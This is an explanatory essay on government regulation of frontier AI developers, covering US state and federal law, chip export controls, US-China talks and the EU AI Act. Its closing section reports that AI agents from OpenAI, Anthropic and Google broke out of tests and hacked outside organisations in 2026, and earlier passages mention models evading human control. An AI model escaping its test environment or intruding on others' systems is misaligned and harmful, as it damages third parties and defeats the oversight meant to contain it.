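# Government regulation of frontier AI developers, and why the United States is likely to lead it

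## What it means to regulate a frontier AI developer

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are called frontier models, and the companies are called frontier developers or frontier labs. The usual examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) named the same five among the firms that a draft federal bill would reach.

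Several of these companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other developers have announced similar aims, some using terms such as "powerful AI" or "superintelligence". Because these definitions differ so much, the main American bills and state laws define the companies by something countable, usually the amount of computation used in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

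*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that gave this debate its framework, defines frontier models by their potential danger, as highly capable foundation models (trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a regulator to apply.

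### Voluntary commitments and formal regulation

A developer can make promises to a government without being legally bound by them. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made several promises to President Biden, which are recorded in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to guard unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The law firm Jones Day, in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described the commitments as non-binding, and the White House document provides for no penalties or inspectors. Much government testing is also voluntary, including the work that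 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, does with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Formal regulation consists of legal duties enforceable through penalties or court orders. A duty may be light, such as publishing a document, or heavy, such as getting permission before releasing a model. Either kind counts as formal regulation if the company cannot withdraw from it and a court or an official, rather than the company, makes the final decision on whether it has complied.

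A voluntary safety promise can have some legal force, because American consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices. A company that advertises such a promise and then breaks it may be sued for misleading its customers, though companies can avoid that risk by promising less.

### The case for binding rules

The argument for regulation begins with the harm a model can do to outsiders. A developer collects the revenue from its model, but if someone uses the model to spread a pathogen or disable a power grid, most of the loss falls on people who never bought anything from the company. Economists call this a negative externality, and Anderljung and colleagues gave it as a reason for guardrails. A firm that weighs only its own gains and losses will spend less on safety than the public would want. The problem is worse because running a finished model costs far less than training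 one, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. A developer also can't easily recall a model once other people have copies of the weights. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

Competition then discourages restraint, because a developer that holds a model back for three more months of testing gives its rivals three months to win its customers. Every developer might prefer that all of them test for longer, but none would want to be the only one doing so. A law that binds them all removes that disadvantage, which no company can do through a promise of its own. This argument rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement, and some incentives favor safety. Anderljung and colleagues noted that consumer demand can reward compliance with safety standards, though buyers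 mostly want products that are safe for themselves and give less weight to the safety of strangers. A law also binds only the developers within its jurisdiction, so a competitor outside it keeps any advantage it gains from being less careful.

The last step is to give the regulator its own information. The developer sees the test results and near misses, and its staff may use a model internally for some time before the public hears of it. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found that regulators had little visibility into AI models, and that most of what they had came from private efforts. Without its own information, a regulator depends on the industry it oversees and may end up serving it.

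Developers also don't know everything their models can do. Specific abilities can appear quite suddenly as models grow, and users have discovered others after release, such as that a model solves problems better when asked to reason step by step. A duty to disclose therefore reveals only what the developer has looked for, which is a reason to require testing as well.

### The case for waiting

California came close to binding rules in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom's reasons remain a good statement of the case against such rules. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. In the absence of federal law, it would have set a de facto national standard, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney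 general and keep the ability to switch off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power and set up a state Board of Frontier Models.

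Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and scale. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He wanted rules to follow evidence about how the technology was developing. Although he disputed the timing and target of regulation, he accepted the need for it and wrote that the consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable".

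The evidence of risk is stronger now than it was in 2023, at least for cyberattacks. That year, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged a continuing debate about the nature and scope of the danger, and judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have the capabilities they feared. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the new Congress to focus on cybersecurity, especially after recent breaches involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

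A more durable worry is that early rules will lock in the wrong practices. Methods for testing dangerous capabilities are young, and a statute that prescribes today's tests could force companies to keep running them after better ones exist. Anderljung and colleagues warned of this "ossification", and added that rules could burden safety research and strengthen the incumbents, who can best afford to comply. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI systems, agrees that technology outruns law, but wants governments to act now by licensing competing verifiers, who can improve their methods as the science improves, and revoking the licences of those whose work fails. Fathom is advocating its own idea, but its argument has merit. Ossification is a strong objection to a law that prescribes a particular test, but a much weaker one to a law that makes a developer publish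 whatever tests it runs.

Existing law already covers much of the harm, as opponents of new rules can point out. Hacking and fraud are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and a person injured by a careless company can often sue it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that present law should already cover someone who deliberately builds a narrow model for a dangerous purpose, such as designing toxic compounds. But most of this law applies after the injury. That is tolerable for a defective product, because the prospect of paying damages deters carelessness and the money does some good afterwards. After an event that kills thousands of people, compensation repairs little, and the company may not be able to pay it.

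So the disagreement is largely about whether convincing evidence will come before a disaster or only when one happens. Despite his objections, Newsom wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

Anderljung and colleagues named three things a government needs if it decides to act. The group, which called for government intervention, included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that intervention would affect. Not every contributor endorsed every claim.

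Regulation first requires agreed standards for what a careful developer does. The group's initial list had developers assess each model for dangerous capabilities and controllability, let outside experts examine it, decide whether and how to release it based on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Regulators also need visibility into what companies are building, which they can get from mandatory reports, audits and protected whistleblowers. Finally, they need a way to make companies comply with the standards. The options range from voluntary certification, to an authority that can fine companies, to a licence that a company must hold before it releases a model or perhaps even trains one. The group expected self-regulation to fall short, and would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities. Enforcement depends on both standards and visibility, because regulators need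 written rules to enforce and a way to detect breaches.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute meets any of the three for frontier developers as a class. The existing binding law comes from the states. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature at the time, but by September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) included it among the state frontier safety laws.

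The three state measures have done the most to improve visibility. They require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. To enforce compliance, California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires outside audits. The measures do much less to set standards. Each developer still largely decides for itself which risks are too great and which safeguards are enough, so a company can satisfy much of this law by describing its practices accurately and following them.

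### How a rule becomes binding in the United States

In the United States, both the national (federal) government and the fifty states make law. Four kinds of legal act matter for AI developers, and they differ greatly in strength.

A federal statute is the strongest form of regulation. The House of Representatives and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or have his veto overridden by two-thirds of each chamber. A statute can impose duties and fines on private companies, create an agency to supervise them and override state law. It must respect constitutional rights, such as free speech, and rest on a power that the Constitution gives to Congress. For AI companies, this is mainly the power to regulate commerce between the states and with other countries, which is why the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" recurs throughout the FRONTIER Act. A bill has no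 legal force until it is enacted, and most bills never are. Saxena reported that eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Congress often leaves the details of regulation to an agency. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and adopts a final rule, which binds companies much as the statute does. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and would require a review of them at least once a year, which partly addresses the worry that rules will be slow to change. An agency has only the powers that Congress has granted it, and a company can ask a court to strike down a rule that exceeds them. Agencies also publish policy statements, which explain how they interpret the law and carry less legal weight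 than rules. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that would treat federal rules as overriding some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

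An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It needs no vote and can take effect at once. A president can use one to decide what agencies buy, which lawsuits they bring and how they use their existing powers, but not to create new duties or fines for private companies. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, for example, set up a team of government lawyers to challenge those laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money, but it did not repeal any of them. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a Republican like Trump, said that "an executive order can't block states", as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) recorded in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A later president can cancel an order with a signature, and Congress can override one by statute. Six senators introduced a bill to override the December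 order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026), though Trump could veto it.

State law binds companies that do business in the state, including those with headquarters elsewhere. California's laws are especially important because, by Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were there in 2024. Developers have little reason to build a separate model for each state, so one strict state can change practice across the country. But Congress can override state laws (called preemption), and courts can strike down those that conflict with the Constitution or federal law.

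### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House.
- October 2023 to January 2025: President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- September 2025 onwards: California enacted SB 53, the first state law aimed at frontier developers, and New York and Illinois followed.
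- July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which by 1 December Trahan was rewriting without Obernolte's agreement to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

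## Why the United States has the most power over frontier developers

A government's power over frontier developers depends mostly on where the companies, their staff and their computers are. The argument that the United States has more of this power than any other country goes as follows:

1. American companies build the most capable models.
2. A government can command the companies, people and data centres on its own territory.
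3. The United States also controls inputs, chiefly advanced chips, that developers elsewhere need.
4. American rules would therefore reach the frontier more directly than any other country's rules.

The US government has the most power over frontier developers, but it might choose not to use it, because the lead in AI that gives it this power also gives it more to lose.

### Who builds the most capable models

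Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI set further records with o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November, and OpenAI regained it in December. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.3. American-owned companies made all of these record-holders. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within half a point of GPT-5.5 Pro's score in June, while Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models of the time, scored 153.2 in May.

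"American-owned" is more accurate than "American" because Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom, while a newer Epoch table lists it under the United States. If the model counts as British, the UK held the world record for AI capabilities for about three weeks in late 2025. The United States can regulate DeepMind through Alphabet, but Parliament could also regulate the London office and the people who work there, which gives Britain power over DeepMind that it doesn't have over any other frontier developer.

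The index covers only models that outsiders can test. A developer may keep a stronger one for internal use, and a secret state project would not appear in the index. But the distribution of computers makes it unlikely that the strongest model is hidden abroad, since training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips.

### Where the computers are

Different ways of measuring the American share of the world's AI computing power give similar results. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, puts about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. According to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, played only marginal roles as of May 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up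 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

Ownership of computing power is even more lopsided. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The largest site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

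The location of a data centre matters because enforcement ultimately depends on physical access. Officials can enter a building on their own territory, serve a court order on its managers and, if the managers ignore it, cut off the electricity. They can rarely do any of this abroad without the host government's help. American officials would still need legal authority, and a developer could challenge them in court. They would also need to know that a training run was about to start, and at present they rely largely on the company to tell them.

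OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its own from Google and Amazon. A government that wanted to stop a training run could therefore give the order to the supplier as well as to the developer, and all five suppliers are American.

### How chip export controls work

American power over foreign developers comes mainly from export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone exports a listed item. In October 2022 the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, used this power to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. A year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the restrictions. Nvidia had been selling Chinese buyers versions of its chips that exchanged data slowly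 enough to stay under the original limit. The new rule replaced that limit with one on performance density, meaning computing power relative to chip size. To stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, it also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

The licence requirement covers certain companies as well as countries. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before the latest changes an exporter needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to ship them anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Officials review each application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

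Nvidia designs its chips in California but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would do little. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to a foreign-made item if the maker used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory was itself a product of that technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on some American tools. TSMC therefore needs the US government's permission to send a covered chip to a Chinese customer, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the same method to chipmaking machinery.

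Chip factories also have to check who their customers are acting for, because a front company could place an order on behalf of a banned one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for factories and for the firms that package finished chips. A November 2026 rule also requires these companies to have a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless the designer has approved or authorised status. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based outside Taiwan and a list of friendly countries cannot qualify as authorised, which excludes even Israeli firms that lack prior approval.

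These controls give Washington a great deal of power, but it shares that power with its allies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Netherlands and Japan have their own export restrictions alongside the American ones. ASML has told investors to expect about 20% of this year's revenue from China, so the Dutch have a commercial reason to resist tighter rules. The United States can threaten to cut off a company such as TSMC from American technology, but carrying out the threat would badly hurt the United States, because Nvidia, Google and others rely on TSMC's factories.

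China has leverage too, through rare earths and other materials that chipmakers use. In October 2025 it announced worldwide export controls on rare earths. In a deal later that month, Beijing agreed to suspend those controls and Washington agreed to suspend its new "Affiliates Rule", which extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*). The American suspension was to last until 9 November 2026.

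### Rented computing abroad

A Chinese developer that cannot buy restricted chips may be able to rent them from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. It would send its training program over the internet and download the finished model. In older guidance, the bureau told cloud companies that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the supplier ships nothing to the user.

On 16 November 2026 the bureau took a different view in an interim rule. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China and other restricted countries more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them,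 a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. This threshold is low, since at typical efficiency 750 such chips would need about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in the main American bills.

The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a foreign data centre starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, the change of use requires permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The bureau adds connected sites together, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work over several of them. Exporters must check who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already supply significant computing power to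 the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products for online shoppers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a heightened risk of diversion, but it exempts companies based in the United States. A separate licence requirement covers chips bound for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Lau and colleagues reported that a week after releasing the rule, the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed had become a major Nvidia customer, which suggests that restricted chips were reaching China despite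 the earlier controls.

A court may strike down part of the rule. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its authority to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, therefore questions whether existing law authorises the whole rule. The rule's effects will also depend on enforcement, since American officials cannot easily see what a program in Kuala Lumpur is computing, or for whom.

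### Sales to China and the defence bill

The administration used the same authority to loosen controls on chip exports to China at the start of 2026. It had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried this out on 15 January by moving the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The seller must show that the exports won't delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. Export rules are exempt from the usual period of public comment, and this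 one took effect on the day the bureau published it.

By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records released by the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. That is more than four times the number of chips in the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. None had shipped by May. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports, according to press reports cited by TIME, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Nvidia has long argued that export bans push Chinese customers towards Huawei. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI progress, and that the United States was in effect "equipping its leading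 strategic competitor".

Congress is now trying to take some of this discretion away from the president. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December the leaders and committee chairs whose consent was needed had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which could settle part of the doubt about the November rule. (Lau and colleagues had described a November draft as a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips.) The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. The Match Act, which covers chipmaking machinery, would have American officials negotiate with allies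 before imposing controls on foreign toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. As of 4 December 2026 neither chamber had voted on the final text, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### One training run and four governments

Suppose a California company is about to start a training run in Tennessee, and some of its staff believe the resulting model could escape human control. Foreign governments learn of this and want to prevent the training run. The table compares what each could do to the company.

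| Action | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Congress could authorise inspectors and courts could enforce their access; federal testing is voluntary today | Can demand information from companies that offer models in the EU, but cannot enter a Tennessee data centre | By agreement with the company, or by new law for offices in Britain | No practical means |
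| Halt the run | Yes, with a suitable statute | Only indirectly, by threatening access to its market | Only indirectly | No |
| Fine | Yes, for breach of a legal duty; California already can under SB 53 | Yes, for breaches of its AI Act | Would need new law on frontier safety | Only for business done in China |
| Block sales | Yes, with a suitable statute | Yes, within the EU | With new law, within the UK | Yes, but the leading US developers sell little there |
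| Deny chips | Export controls do not cover chips used at home; a new statute could | Dutch limits on chipmaking tools might affect later chips, not this run | Very little | Rare-earth controls might disrupt later chip production, not this run |

Only the United States could stop the training run directly. The European Union has influence because a developer that wants to sell to several hundred million Europeans would be reluctant to defy it. That influence is weakest when the danger comes before any sale, for instance if the model escapes during training or the company plans to keep it for internal research. Britain would have much more power if the company were Google DeepMind and the researchers were in London.

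Most of the United States' powers over frontier developers are conditional. Congress has not passed a law that sets up inspections or emergency orders for frontier models, and the chip export controls, the government's most developed tool, don't cover chips used inside the country. Officials can prevent a Chinese company from renting 750 chips in Malaysia, but no comparable rule applies to a company that installs several hundred thousand in a Tennessee warehouse.

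### Whether developers could move abroad

A company facing strict American rules could threaten to leave. Changing its legal headquarters would be the easy part, and taking the model along has become easier because the United States gave up an export control well suited to preventing that. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and applications would be refused by default for all but 18 friendly countries and territories (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework containing this requirement, and the November 2026 rule repealed it.

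The computers are harder to move. Under present rules, a developer that went to Britain or Canada would not need American licences for its chips, but the bureau could extend the licence requirement to more countries without a comment period. A developer that moved its headquarters out of the United States would lose the exception that American companies have in Malaysia and Singapore. Wherever it went, it would have to find enough electricity and finished data centres to replace the ones it left, and some of its researchers would refuse to go. Congress could also apply the same safety duties to any model sold in the United States, whatever the developer's nationality, so moving would gain the company little unless it was willing to give up its American customers, who are its largest market.

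A gradual shift seems more plausible than a sudden exit. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, about 60% of the world's AI computing power is always less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6, ignoring chips that wear out). The American share could therefore fall quite fast if developers began to put most of their new data centres elsewhere, even if they kept all their existing American ones running. A company might do this as readily for cheap electricity as to avoid regulation. However, American courts could still give the company orders about its foreign sites as long as its headquarters and managers stayed in the United States.

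### The race with China

President Trump has shown little wish to use this power on American developers. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements and needed watching. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

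There is a serious argument for this reluctance, because the American lead is small. On Epoch's index, Qwen3.7-Max scored almost the same in May 2026 as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. By the same comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, lagged by about seven and a half months, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, by about five. These figures are approximate, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Qwen3.7-Max runs from 150.8 to 160.4, and they compare only public releases. Still, they suggest that a law delaying American developers by half a year could eliminate most of their lead.

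In an ordinary industry, a country can lose a six-month lead and win it back. That may not be true of AI if companies achieve recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems with little human help. The first developer to achieve it could pull further ahead every month, so a short delay might decide which government has the stronger military and sets the rules for everyone else. Chinese developers would keep working while an American law slowed their American competitors. Several of them publish their weights, so the dangerous capability would become available anyway, on terms the US government had no part in setting. If all this is right, the law would only delay the danger slightly and let a rival control the technology.

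The strength of the race argument depends on what the law requires. Publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents takes some staff time, and nobody has shown that the state laws requiring this have delayed a model by months. A pause, or a licence that takes half a year to obtain, could cause that kind of delay. The race is therefore a strong argument against the heaviest rules, but people often use it against disclosure too, where it is weak.

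The lag also depends partly on American policy, because the United States can slow China with export controls. If Egan is right that chips are China's main constraint, strict controls could make up for some of the time spent on safety testing. A government that took the race seriously would presumably tighten those controls before giving up on safety rules at home. Approving 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States cannot spare a few weeks for testing.

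A more basic reply is that the race argument assumes whoever builds the most powerful system will control it. If the main danger is that nobody can control it, building it first is worth much less, and the harm would extend beyond the builder's borders. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. That is one executive's opinion about a hypothetical system, but anyone who shares it has a reason to slow down even if China doesn't, because losing control is a risk as well as losing the race.

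Open-weight models limit what the United States can achieve by controlling its own developers. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, whose score of 152.7 falls just short of the one Gemini 3 Pro had reached seven months before. Anyone with enough hardware can run it, and no government can recall it. Even perfect control over American developers would therefore delay the spread of a similar capability without safeguards by perhaps half a year or a little more. That delay is still worth having if the government uses the time, for example to repair the software weaknesses that a new model can find, but it is a poor basis for a plan to keep the capability out of circulation permanently.

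### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The other way to reduce the disadvantages of acting alone is to persuade China to act too. After President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They also agreed to regular talks, which the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

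Before leaving for Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology, and he warned against illusions about their differences, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent disclosed this agreement in a television interview, but none of the written statements from the talks mentioned it. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

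None of this binds a developer in either country. An incident channel helps governments avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but it doesn't make the accident less likely. The exchange on testing could matter more. If officials in both countries came to use similar tests, each could judge the other's precautions better, and an American legislator could no longer assume that stricter testing at home would go unmatched. There is no agreed test yet, and no way to check whether a Chinese developer has run one. Washington has something to offer in return because it decides which chips China may buy, and the 2025 deal over rare earths showed that each government will lift a restriction to get the other to lift one.

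## Whether other governments have already gone first

A government can lead on AI regulation by being the first to pass a law, by being the first to impose rules on companies while they are still training or testing a model, before its release, or by having the most effect on what developers do. A government that leads in one of these ways doesn't always lead in the others. The European Union has a detailed statute on frontier models and the United States doesn't, yet in June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department cut Europe off from two of the most capable models in the world.

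### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. Companies have had to meet its duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. In *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material.

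Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk, a threshold one-tenth of that in the main American bills. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, according to its *Article 51*, and is now reviewing it. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be well before training ends.

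Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, and protect the models and the hardware they run on.

The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of these details. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework, gives the AI Office a report on each new model and normally brings in outside evaluators. It also reports incidents by deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's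 health. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and said its enforcement would focus on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must persuade the Commission that it meets them in some other way.

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). No Chinese company was on the list when TechInformed reported on it.

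For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Alphabet took in about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine on that revenue would exceed $10 billion. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though it prefers to start with informal talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

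### Enforcement since August 2026

The new powers arrived just after a serious accident in July 2026, when agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

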